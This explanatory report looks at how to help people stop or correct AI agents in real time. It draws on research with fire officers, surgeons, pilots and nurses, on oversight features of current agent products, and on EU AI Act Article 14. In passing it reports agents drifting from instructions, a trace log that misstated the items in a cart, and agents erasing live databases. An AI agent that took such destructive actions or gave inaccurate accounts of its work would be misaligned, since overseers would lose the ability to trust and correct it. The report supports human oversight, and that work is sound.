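# What Explanations Help a Person Stop or Correct an AI Agent in Real Time

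## What it takes to stop or correct a running agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input between them. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent booking a trip may open websites, compare fares and fill in forms before the person who asked for the trip looks at the screen again. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test when selecting 30 prominent products to document. A system qualified only if it could select its own tools, had write access to a computer, and could reliably make three or more tool calls on its own (a tool call is one use of outside software, such as a web search or a file edit).

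The overseer is the person who watches an agent and can intervene when something goes wrong. An intervention means stopping the agent, blocking one of its actions, correcting its course or taking over its task. With consumer and coding agents, the overseer is usually the user, who wanted a job done and now also has to supervise it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone has to judge an agent's work while it runs, because checking only the finished output misses errors and no developer can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. But they point out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. A designer or another piece of software therefore has to decide what the overseer reads.

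An explanation here is information selected to help the overseer understand what the agent is doing, why, or what will follow. An alarm, such as a red border or a beep, signals only that something needs attention, not what it is. A raw log gives more information but is less helpful, because it holds every command and response in order, and the one line that matters may be several hundred lines up. Most products show something in between, called a trace, which is a running record of an agent's plans, actions, stated reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" to mean everything a system displays about its progress, so a trace can contain explanations without being one.

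Explanations come in two main forms. A cue is an observable sign that an experienced person uses to recognize what kind of situation this is. A cue-based explanation points out the few cues that matter now and leaves the conclusion to the overseer. A narrative explanation links events, causes and intentions into a story of what the agent is doing and why. It gives more information than a cue-based explanation but takes longer to read.

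### Four steps and a time budget

To intervene, an overseer must notice that something may be wrong, understand what is happening, choose a response and act on it. Each step can fail separately. The overseer may be looking at another window, or may see an odd detail and misread it. Even an overseer who understands the problem can hesitate between stopping the agent and correcting it, or press a key that does not do what they expected.

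All four steps draw on the same supply of time:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act < time left before the harm is irreversible*

The clock starts when the first sign of trouble appears on the screen, whether or not anyone is looking.

ChatGPT can already fill out forms on sites where the user has signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Suppose an agent has put an old delivery address on an order form and will submit it in 8 seconds, after which nobody can cancel the order. Noticing takes the overseer 3 seconds and pressing the stop button takes 1, which leaves 4 seconds for both understanding the problem and choosing a response. At about 250 words a minute, the overseer can read some 16 words in that time, such as "Delivery address on this form is your old one. You gave the new one this morning." Reading that message would leave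 about a sixth of a second to consider it.

These numbers are made up, and real ones will vary with the person and the task, but each extra word of explanation always uses time that the overseer could have spent deciding. Shortening the message to "Form has your old address" cuts the reading time to 1.2 seconds and leaves 2.8 for the decision. But the shorter message omits the evidence (the new address from this morning), so the overseer has to remember it or trust the warning without it.

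The steps need not follow the strict sequence used in the sum. An experienced person may recognise a familiar problem and know at once what to do, which psychologists call a recognition-primed decision. Understanding and choosing then take hardly any time. Where a pause does no harm, the overseer can also stop the agent first and read afterwards. In the example, stopping first takes only 4 of the 8 seconds.

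Stopping first works only if the control halts the agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pressing Escape interrupts the agent's turn, but typing a message and pressing Enter does not. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* explains that the program queues the message and, if tool calls are running, delivers it once they finish. If an overseer sends "wrong folder" during a deletion, the deletion still goes through, even though the overseer noticed the problem, understood it, chose a response and acted within the time available.

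The time available to intervene also depends on the software. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's rewind function restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but not files that it changed through shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The same change can therefore be reversible or not, depending on how the agent made it. Unless the overseer has a backup, they have far less time to stop a change made through a shell command. An explanation that mentions only what will change, and not how, omits the information they need to judge how much time they have.

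### Live intervention, approval and review

People oversee agents in three settings. In live intervention, the overseer watches the agent work, and each action goes ahead unless the overseer steps in. In approval before an action, the agent stops at a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse one action, and proceeds only if the overseer approves. In review afterwards, the overseer checks the result after the agent finishes and may repair it.

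*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found people setting constraints in advance, following execution as it happens and reviewing results afterwards. How closely they watched varied with risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. Constraints set in advance can prevent a bad action, but this report does not count them as interventions because the agent has not yet done anything a person could observe.

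With practice, the same person may move from approving each step to intervening while the agent runs. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on a study by Anthropic. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, on the same study, describes experienced users who stop approving each step but interrupt more often when something seems unusual. The Decoder judged that increase in interruptions to be small. An approval prompt waits for the user's answer, but users who intervene live have limited time to act because the agent keeps running.

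A finding about reviewing an agent's finished work may not hold for overseeing a live run, or the reverse. In one of their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave participants a task that the agent had already finished and asked whether its answer was correct. Besides having more time, such a reviewer knows there is something to judge, and can read the trace in any order and compare an early step with the outcome. A live overseer has a partial record and no outcome, and must first notice which moment in a long, uneventful run calls for judgement. A summary that helps a reviewer find the faulty step might be useless live, because nobody can write it until the step is over. Detailed evidence that improves a reviewer's verdict might, with 8 seconds to go, use up the time the overseer had to act.

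Approval falls between the two. The prompt halts the work and marks the place, so the overseer doesn't have to notice the action on their own, and a study of approval therefore provides little evidence about whether they would have. The prompt also removes the deadline, so in principle the overseer can read for as long as they like. In practice, people who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them closely, and an explanation that works well on the first prompt of the day may not help on the fiftieth.

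### What agent products show in late 2026

Magentic-UI, the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, controls an agent that operates a web browser, and it combines most of the current tools for overseeing an agent in one window. Before the run, the user can read and edit the agent's plan. During the run, one panel lists each action in text, with a summary for each group of actions, and another shows the live browser next to screenshots taken at regular intervals. The agent waits for approval before an irreversible step, and the user can take over the browser at any time. The final answer comes with a written summary.

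A person who can see all of these on the screen still has to decide which one to believe. Twelve people tried the interface in a first study that mixed live watching, approval and review, and one of them ended up with garlic puffs and fries in an order that should have been a pizza. The participant believed the log, which recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the browser showed that it had added only two.

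Commercial products offer these devices unevenly. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces with visible reasoning in 10 of the 30 agents they studied, and summarised reasoning without detailed traces in another 6. Five offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions in real time. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent, while four ran autonomously with no documented stop option. On some business platforms, users could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Two of the five browser agents gave users no easy way to steer or intervene until the task was over, so no explanation could have supported a live intervention. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same distinction between a trace, which records what an agent did, and a checkpoint, which determines when a person or a policy can stop it.

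Since then the main developers have moved some of the checking from the user to software. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests before they go ahead. Auto mode gives that job to a second AI model, called the classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sends approval prompts to the user by default, but a setting can send eligible prompts to a reviewer agent instead.

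ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer office tasks, lets users review progress, answer questions, change direction and approve important actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. By default it needs the user's permission before it uses a website, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports, and consequential actions need a separate confirmation. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives users something close to a set of cues by listing what to check before confirming: the website and recipient, the details of the item or reservation, any change of price or account, and the proposed action. The same page advises users to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong website, but users will not see this if they have left the conversation, and the page notes that tasks can continue in the background after they leave.

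So a typical user at the end of 2026 sees fewer prompts than a year earlier and has a longer trace available to read. Some products are trying to compensate with selected warnings. Claude Code has an optional feature, off by default, in which a side agent rereads the conversation from time to time during longer tasks and looks for one thing the user may have missed, such as a tradeoff the main agent made without pointing it out. A short note alerts the user, who can open a longer explanation beneath it.

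Article 14 of the EU AI Act will make some of these abilities compulsory. People who oversee a high-risk AI system will have to be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, stay alert to over-relying on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and halt the system safely (European Commission, *Article 14*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, changed the timetable after delays in preparing technical standards. The requirement will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Article 14 mentions a stop button but sets no limit on how long an overseer may take to understand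 enough to press it.

### How to measure an intervention

Researchers can compare explanations using four measures. One is time to intervene, which runs from the first visible sign of a bad action to when the intervention takes effect. It differs from the time a reviewer needs to find an error in finished work. Researchers can calculate it only for people who did intervene, so an explanation that leads slow readers to give up without intervening can appear to speed everyone up.

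The share of bad actions caught is the number of bad actions the overseer stopped or corrected in time, divided by the total number of bad actions. In a review study, the nearest equivalent is the share of errors found. A person could catch every bad action by stopping everything, so the third measure counts false stops, which are interventions on acceptable actions. If an agent takes 100 actions, 5 of them bad, and the overseer stops 10, including 4 of the bad ones, the overseer has caught 80 percent of the bad actions and wrongly stopped about 6 percent of the acceptable ones. Because bad actions were rare, even that low rate of false stops made 6 of the 10 stops unnecessary, and an overseer with that experience may well become slower to intervene.

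An approval rate doesn't show whether an overseer refuses the right actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If 3 percent of the proposed actions were bad, an overseer could reach that rate by refusing all the bad actions and nothing else, or by refusing only harmless ones.

The last measure is how confident overseers are in their own judgement. This is useful to record alongside accuracy because a person who feels sure stops looking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned interface with 12 people who reviewed an agent's work afterwards. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent had been right. Measuring only speed would have made the new interface look like an improvement,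 though 12 people are too few to determine the size of any of these effects.

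## How firefighters, surgeons and pilots decide under time pressure

People had to stop or correct fast-moving work long before AI agents existed. Fire officers pull crews out of buildings, surgeons stop partway through operations, and airline crews abandon landings. How they decide matters here because an explanation can only help if it fits the way its reader thinks. Field research suggests that when time is short, experienced people rarely list their options, score each one and pick the best, so a table of options may not be the best explanation for an overseer.

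None of this research involved an AI agent. Nearly all of it concerns decisions made in real time, although researchers learned about most of them afterwards, from interviews and accident reports.

### Naturalistic decision making

Naturalistic decision making is a research programme that studies how experienced people make decisions at work, under time pressure and with unclear goals and unreliable information. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, contrasts it with laboratory research, in which novices usually get an artificial task, clear instructions and plenty of time. Field tasks seldom have one right answer, so the programme uses experts' strategies as its standard. The comparison favours the field studies. Klein, a psychologist, helped found the programme and was writing for the US Army institute that had paid for much of the early work.

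Researchers did early fieldwork with fire officers in 1985. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the US Navy's most technologically advanced ships, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. The Navy responded by funding research on decisions under stress, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). In 1989 about 30 researchers who had studied firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and others met to look for common ground.

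Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, argued that designers learn what an operator's task is, such as protecting an aircraft from threats, but rarely learn which decisions the task involves or how operators make them. Similarly, the designer of an agent interface may know that users have to supervise the agent, but not that they have to decide whether a folder is the one they meant. The designer needs to know about that decision to choose what to show on the screen.

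### The critical decision method

Researchers look for those decisions by interviewing people about real incidents. Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed the technique while working with fire officers, according to *Critical Decision Method* on Gary Klein's website. Their full report on that work, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), describes interviews of about two hours, which went roughly like this:

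1. The officer and the interviewer settle on an incident, preferably a recent one, that was hard to command.
2. The officer tells the whole story from the alarm onwards, with as little interruption as possible.
3. The two go back over it and build a timeline of what happened, how long each thing took, and what the officer could see and knew at each moment.
4. The interviewer marks the decision points, meaning moments when someone could have done something else.
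5. At each decision point the interviewer asks about the goal, the information available, any other options the officer considered, the reason for the choice and the time it took. The interviewer also asks what a less experienced officer might have got wrong.

That last question brings out knowledge that experts no longer notice they have. One officer had sent a hose crew into a burning house to attack the fire from inside, which sounds like routine procedure. Further questions revealed that a crew could have gone round the back and broken some windows. They might have reached the fire sooner, but water from behind would have driven the fire further into the house.

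Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked the nurses about particular babies and drew up a list of cues from their answers. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and led to a training programme that teaches new nurses the early signs.

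### What the fire officers reported

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience and a minimum of 12. The officers described 32 incidents, in which the researchers found 156 decision points. One fire, at an oil pumping station, was so large that the researchers counted it as three incidents. It turned out so differently from the rest that it needs its own column.

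| How the officer reached the decision | All other incidents | Pumping station | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 117 | 10 | 127 |
| Deliberated between options | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Had to invent a course of action | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 134 | 22 | 156 |

The officers therefore compared options at about 12 percent of the decision points. (Elsewhere Klein and colleagues count 16 comparisons instead of 18, which would make it 10 percent.) Even when officers did compare options, they usually chose based on one consideration, such as safety or speed.

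Officers seldom recognized a situation by remembering one particular fire. They had seen so many house fires that their memories had merged into a general idea of how a house fire goes. An officer recalled something specific only three times. In one case, an officer saw a billboard above a burning roof, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

The officers at the pumping station had no such experience to draw on. An oil tank ruptured and sent up a wall of flame over 50 feet high, and fire companies from six small towns had to work out on the spot who was in charge. They argued over every move for two days and spent the third planning. Eventually they brought in consultants who had fought fires that size and saw at once what to do. So fire officers went back to comparing options slowly when the situation was unfamiliar. This was a single fire, and much of the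 deliberation took place in groups, so it is limited evidence about how one person decides.

About 78 percent of all the decisions took less than a minute by the officers' own estimates. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this counts only the time to choose an action and excludes the time officers spent working out what was going on, which in many cases was the more important part. For an overseer with a few seconds left, recognition may cut the time needed to choose an action to almost nothing without reducing the time needed to understand the situation.

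### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues built a model of decision making from these accounts. In its later form, an experienced person who recognises a situation knows at once which cues deserve attention, what to expect next, which goals make sense, and what action is typical.

The model has three variants. In the simplest, and probably the most common, the person recognises the situation and acts.

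In another variant, the situation is unclear or doesn't match what the person expected, so they have to work out what is happening. Klein notes that one way is to build a story that explains the evidence. If several interpretations are possible, the person may build a story for each and judge which is most plausible.

In the remaining variant, the person understands the situation but isn't sure the typical action will work. They imagine carrying it out, which psychologists call mental simulation. If nothing goes wrong in the simulation, they take the action. If they spot a flaw, they try to repair the plan, and if they can't, they move on to the next most typical action. They never compare two options, and they look for one that works, whether or not it is the best.

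One of the incidents shows how the model applies to an intervention. A captain led a crew into a house with smoke on the first floor and saw flames shooting up in an adjoining room. In the model's terms, the flames were the cue and the goal was to put the fire out. The typical action was to spray the flames with water, and the captain expected the room to cool. The crew did this, but the room stayed unusually hot and was unusually quiet. The captain had no idea why but ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, part of the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement, where the water couldn't reach it.

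The captain attributed the decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues explain it as a response to a mismatch between cues, since heat, sound and the effect of water normally go together and this time they did not. The captain gave the order to leave without working out what was happening in the basement, because it was enough to know that something expected had failed to happen.

Some officers knew how soon an expected change should appear. At a plastics factory fire, one officer knew that if the water was reaching the source, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it hadn't after about 30 seconds, the officer concluded that the fire was burning further inside. An overseer could similarly use information about what should appear on the screen, and by when, if an agent's current step is working.

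Mental simulation has its own weaknesses, as a rescue from a highway overpass showed. A lieutenant had to secure a semi-conscious woman who was lying face down across the metal supports of a road sign. The standard harness fastens from the front, and the lieutenant imagined turning her over but saw that this would endanger her and the crew. The lieutenant then imagined attaching the harness from behind, which would have strained her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same problem, and the lieutenant couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. In less than a minute, the lieutenant had rejected these options and thought of a ladder belt, which has one buckle and goes on easily from behind.

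Mental simulation catches only the problems that a person thinks to imagine. The ladder belt was sized for firefighters in thick coats, and the woman slid through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder just below. A rope around her wrists would have worked, but firefighters no longer thought of ropes as rescue tools, and the lieutenant never considered one.

Klein and colleagues predicted from these findings that people under time pressure would ignore a system that offered them options, or do worse with it, and would do better with one that helped them understand the situation. They did not test this prediction, which favours a display of cues over a ranked list of responses. They also noticed that a display cannot convey some cues. The officer at the plastics factory judged a roof unsafe because it felt spongy, and nobody can describe that feeling to a person who has never walked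 on such a roof.

### How far to trust the interviews

One objection is that the officers described their decisions after the fact. Thirteen of the 32 incidents had happened more than a year before the interview. The floor collapse had happened ten years before, and the report contains two versions of it. In the main text, the crew gets out and the floor collapses within a minute. In the appendix, the captain is still inside, having stayed because the crew believed a man was missing, and he jumps out of a window when the floor of the next room gives way. Both versions describe the same heat and quiet, but they differ on where the captain was standing when the floor fell, a detail one would expect a person to remember.

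People who act automatically may not know why they acted, and may later give a sensible reason without meaning to mislead anyone. This is a deeper problem than faded memory. Kahneman and Klein accept that it exists, and think researchers should use interview answers to infer how someone decided rather than treat them as direct reports.

The officers rarely felt that they were choosing anything, so interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives, including ones that only a foolish novice would consider. Each decision point added this way raises the share of decisions in which officers compared no options. Klein and colleagues also had no formal check on whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way.

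The researchers had expected fire officers to compare two options at a time, and their interviewers asked about other strategies only when questions about comparisons failed. The officers insisted that they had not compared anything. Later studies rely less on memory. In studies Klein surveyed, some researchers watched videotapes of flight crews handling simulated malfunctions, and others ran exercises with British Army officers. In earlier work with tank platoon leaders, design engineers, firefighters and military planners, recognition accounted for 50 to 95 percent of decision points.

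I think a more important limitation is that Klein and colleagues set out to study how officers decided, not whether they decided well, and some of the decisions were errors.

A captain called to a basement fire in an apartment building quickly mistook it for a new fire that was small enough to contain. Firefighters took hoses to the first, second and third floors in turn, but each time the fire had already climbed past them.

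### Surgeons and the moment to slow down

Surgeons can do much of a familiar operation almost automatically, but a good surgeon has to notice when to stop doing so. Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) interviewed 28 surgeons about this switch from routine to effortful work for *'Slowing down When You Should'*. The surgeons planned some of these switches before the operation, because a scan had shown something abnormal or because a particular step, such as tying certain blood vessels, always calls for care. They made others in response to something unexpected, such as a tumour stuck to the tissue around it. The surgeons said that fatigue and confidence affected whether they slowed down.

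An agent's overseer faces both foreseeable and unexpected moments that need attention. A designer can foresee that a payment or a deletion deserves attention and add a permission prompt there. When something unforeseen happens, the overseer has to notice it or depend on software that does.

Moulton and Regehr (2010) observed five surgeons during 29 operations for *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*. Slowing down ranged from stopping the operation to "fine-tuning", in which the surgeon carries on while attending to a minor event. In the paper, "drifting" means failing to slow down when the situation calls for it. One surgeon in the study, quoted by HealthLeaders, said that bile duct injuries always happen in "easy gall bladders" and recalled chatting during the easy case that went wrong. According to the same article, the error itself is often the only evidence that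 a surgeon has drifted. This suggests that it may also be hard to tell from the outside whether a person overseeing an AI agent is still paying attention.

*The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* describes radiologists who slowed down when an image lacked something they had expected to see, much as the fire captain reacted when water had no effect. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reports that chess experts also switch between intuition and deliberation, depending on the position.

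Most of these surgeons were doing the work themselves, whereas an overseer watches something else do it. Surgeons who supervise trainees come closer to an overseer's position, since they must also decide when to take over. In *Exploring a New Methodological Approach for Capturing the 'Slowing Down' Moments* (2014), ten surgeons who had each done more than 250 keyhole gallbladder removals watched edited videos of six such operations and thought aloud as if they were in the operating room. The researchers compared a subset of the moments at which the surgeons seemed to slow down, and many did not match from one surgeon to the next.

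The surgeons were watching a video and could not intervene, so what they said may differ from what they would have done. Still, a designer who asks one expert which moments of an agent's run to highlight should expect another expert to pick different ones.

### Pilots who continue with the plan

Judith Orasanu and Ute Fischer divided cockpit decisions into two parts, which *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) describes. The crew first assesses the situation by working out what the problem is, how dangerous it is and how much time there is to deal with it. Then the crew chooses a course of action. Sometimes a rule prescribes one, and sometimes there are several acceptable options with different advantages, as when one alternative airport has the right maintenance facilities and another has better connections for the passengers. Occasionally no option exists and the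 crew has to invent one.

This model allows for more comparison of options than the fireground model does. It also separates two errors that call for different help. One is misreading the situation, which leads a crew to solve the wrong problem however good its options are. The other is choosing a bad response after reading the situation correctly, and more evidence about the problem will not help much with that.

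The US National Transportation Safety Board examined 37 accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause, and found that errors in tactical decisions contributed to 25 of them. Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, report that about three-quarters of these errors were plan continuation errors, in which a crew continues with its original plan despite signs that conditions have changed. Most happened during approach and landing. The paper also cites radar research in which pilots were more likely to fly through a thunderstorm the closer they were to the airport.

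Orasanu and Martin suggest four reasons why crews continue:

- The signs are ambiguous, and conditions may worsen so gradually that no single moment seems to call for a new decision.
- The crew underestimates the risk, often because the same gamble has paid off before.
- Safety conflicts with other goals, such as arriving on time or saving fuel.
- The crew does not think through what will happen if it goes on, which is harder to do under stress.

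An overseer has similar reasons to let an agent continue. The agent may drift from its instructions in small steps, earlier runs have usually turned out fine, and the overseer wants the job done. Klein and colleagues found that fire officers also tended to keep fighting a fire after they should have given up on saving the building.

Hindsight makes the size of this effect hard to judge. Investigators study flights that crashed, where continuing looks like a mistake, but in dangerous winds one crew may land safely and the next may crash after making the same decision. Reports of less serious incidents help a little. Among those that pilots of private and small commercial flights filed about weather decisions, 35 percent involved plan continuation, and in about two-thirds of these the pilots said they should have acted differently. But pilots file such reports because something went wrong,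 so the figures don't measure how often crews ignore the signs and land without trouble.

Orasanu and Martin recommend displays that show trends and, where possible, estimate how long the crew has before a condition becomes critical. They warn that such estimates are difficult because they depend so much on context. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent would be a display of what has changed since the overseer approved the plan. A ticked list of completed steps is easier to build but may encourage the overseer to let a bad plan run.

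### When recognition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein spent his studying experts whose intuition seemed to work. They spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed, and ended up agreeing on most of it. Intuition, they say, following the economist Herbert Simon, is recognition. It deserves trust under two conditions:

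1. The environment contains valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
2. The person has had a real chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

Firefighting meets the first condition fairly well, because a building that is about to collapse probably gives some warning. Stock picking fails it, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a broad consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under particular conditions, so this view is not limited to two authors.

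People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches that patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients. This spread the disease, and the resulting cases seemed to confirm the doctor's skill.

People also cannot tell from how confident they feel whether their intuition is sound. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, regardless of its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence can make a person very sure. This is a particular problem for explanations of AI agents, because when the same model writes the plan, the reasons for each step and the closing summary, their agreement is weak evidence that the agent is right.

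People who oversee agents only partly meet the first condition. Some cues are about as good as smoke is for a firefighter, such as the agent opening a website that nobody asked for, or a command that will delete files outside the project folder. A mismatch between two displays can also be a cue. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* distinguishes pilots' use of cues outside the cockpit from their search for coherence, which matters more as their work moves onto screens. The person who ended up with garlic puffs needed to check for coherence, because the log and the browser showed different items in the cart.

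Other cues will not last, because developers keep replacing the models inside agents. Fire still burns the way it did twenty years ago, but a behavior that signalled trouble in one version of an agent may mean nothing in the next.

The second condition is harder to meet. An overseer who blocks an action doesn't see what it would have done, and may never learn whether blocking it was a mistake. When they approve an action with a hidden fault, the damage may appear weeks later or fall on someone else. Because most actions are acceptable, approving without reading usually turns out well, so the overseer learns that reading is unnecessary. Programmers are better placed than most because a failing test can expose a mistake within minutes, but only if the test covers it.

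An overseer may also be an expert in one part of the job and a beginner in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal among professionals. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Similarly, an accountant who spots an odd invoice at a glance may have no intuition for when an agent has misunderstood its instructions. This fits a recent finding that programming skill, but not experience with agents, was associated with catching hidden defects.

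So a designer cannot assume that every user will recognize a problem from experience, as a fire officer does. The warning "Form has your old address" works quickly for almost anyone, because people know where they live. A warning that the agent is about to overwrite a shared project's history works just as quickly for an experienced programmer, but someone who has never lost work that way would need time to read why it matters.

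## Explanations that point to cues

An explanation like "Form has your old address" is easy to write because a program can compare the form with the correct address on record. For most of what an agent does, a designer first has to find out which signs distinguish trouble from ordinary work, and the people who know often can't list them. The nurses who sensed infections in newborn babies had this difficulty. Researchers still got a usable list from them, and designers can use the same method to build cue-based explanations.

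### Getting the signs out of experts

The babies in that study, which Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published in 1993, weighed only a few pounds, and starting antibiotics early could determine whether one survived. In the 1993 report for system designers, Klein writes that the head of the unit later asked Crandall to teach the signs to the staff, although the list had come from those same nurses.

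Militello (1995), who worked for Klein's company, used the same kind of interview in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* to study necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a newborn's bowel becomes infected and dies. It kills 20 to 40 percent of the babies who get it. Nineteen nurses at three hospitals each described a baby whose illness they had correctly suspected. Militello then asked for a case where the nurse's suspicion was wrong and one where the nurse had missed the early signs, because a designer who hears only about successes doesn't learn what a sign looks like when nothing is wrong.

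Nursing textbooks already listed signs of the disease. But they often mixed early signs with late ones, and they concentrated on the belly and said little about the rest of the baby. The nurses' accounts filled both gaps. Early bowel signs include a swelling belly, milk left in the stomach and hidden blood in the stool. Signs of infection elsewhere include a change in colour or activity, more frequent pauses in breathing, and simply the look of the baby. Late bowel signs include a hard or discoloured belly and visible blood. Militello drew three rules from the interviews:

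| What the nurse sees | What the nurse does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs | Watches for more bowel signs and for signs of infection |
| Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection | Usually calls a doctor or the nurse in charge, who may stop the baby's feeds |
| Any late bowel sign | Calls a doctor immediately |

An early sign alone is a poor guide to how much danger a baby is in, because most babies in intensive care show one at some point. For example, nurses mentioned a growing belly in 29 percent of the assessments where they were least worried, about 45 percent at the two middle levels of concern, and 19 percent where they were most worried.

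Several signs together are much stronger evidence of a bad action than one sign alone. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions an agent takes are bad, and a certain sign accompanies 80 percent of the bad actions and 5 percent of the acceptable ones. The sign will appear on 8 bad actions and about 50 acceptable ones, so an action with the sign has only a 1 in 7 chance of being bad. If a second sign is equally good and unrelated to the first, the two will appear together on about 6.4 bad actions and 2.5 acceptable ones, and the chance rises to 72 percent. The increase is smaller if the signs have a common cause. An overseer who waits for both signs will also miss 36 percent of the bad actions. The nurses avoided this problem by looking more closely after one sign and calling for help after several.

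Militello expected the 14 most experienced nurses to differ from the 5 newer ones but found few differences. All the newer nurses had at least two years in nursing, which may be long enough to learn these signs, though it is hard to tell from 5 people.

A designer also has to choose which experts to ask. *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making* (Klein, 2015) describes an experiment in which burglars and police officers, all with years of experience with burglary, judged whether a house was worth burgling. The burglars relied on whether it had an alarm, while the police relied on how easy it was to get in through the ground-floor doors and windows. The people who built a coding agent and the people who have had to recover files after it went wrong may likewise disagree about which cues matter.

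Klein warns that interviews about past incidents yield little where people get no feedback on their decisions, because without an outcome there is no story to remember. Overseers who approve agent actions all day often get no such feedback. One alternative is to give people a staged problem, hold back the information they need, and record what they ask for. A designer could stage an agent run this way, and if most overseers first asked which folder the agent was in, the screen should show the folder.

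### The expected value beside the observed one

In 1988 a side display on the USS Vincennes showed the crew an airliner's altitude as a four-digit number, among other numbers such as speed and heading. The display did not show trends, so by some estimates a crew member had to watch it for 5 to 10 seconds and remember the earlier readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Several people announced that it was descending, although it was climbing.

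Klein puts more blame on the display and rejects the explanation that the crew saw what they expected to see. Later naval tests took up the display problem. A number can serve as a cue only when it is shown with something to compare it to, such as its own recent history or the value it should have. But Klein doubts that a correct altitude trend would have saved the airliner, because the plane kept approaching and did not answer radio warnings. The crew had built a story in which the aircraft was hostile, and one contrary sign might not have changed it.

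Militello recommended a similar display for hospital records, with graphs of how a baby's condition changes and highlighting for values outside the expected range, but did not build or test it. Klein notes that operators in petrochemical plants often mistake the effects of their own adjustments for new symptoms of an accident. A display there should mark when an operator changed something. An overseer who edits a file while an agent is working on it, and then finds unfamiliar text, needs the same kind of mark.

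### Four signs for a coding agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete the old test results from a project called Shop, and the agent prepares a shell command that would delete the entire project folder. Before the command runs, the program around the agent could check four signs:

| Sign | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Folder affected | shop/test-results | shop |
| Files deleted | about 40 | 2,310 |
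| Files with no saved copy | 0 | 212 |
| Live customer data affected | none | none |

The top two rows show whether the command is within the scope of the request, and the bottom two show how bad a mistake would be. The expected folder comes from the user's request, and the expected number of files comes from counting what is in that folder. The program can get the observed values by listing what the command would delete, without deleting it, and comparing that list with the project's version history. None of this relies on the agent's description of the command. The last row is there because agents have erased live databases, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) points out.

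The table has 25 words and takes about 6 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. That suits a permission prompt, because the agent waits. In a live run the overseer needs something like "Deletes 2,310 files, expected 40. No copy of 212", which takes about 2 seconds. But an overseer who sees only the abnormal values cannot know whether the program checked for live data and found none, or never checked. Adding the three words "Other checks normal" would fix this.

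The nurses' rules apply fairly well to AI agents. If a command deletes more files than expected but all of them have copies, the overseer can take a closer look. If it also affects files outside the requested folder and some of the deleted files have no copy, the agent should pause. Stopping a baby's feeds is a minor precaution that the staff can reverse, and the same is usually true of pausing an agent. If the command involves live customer data, the overseer would be justified in stopping the agent at once.

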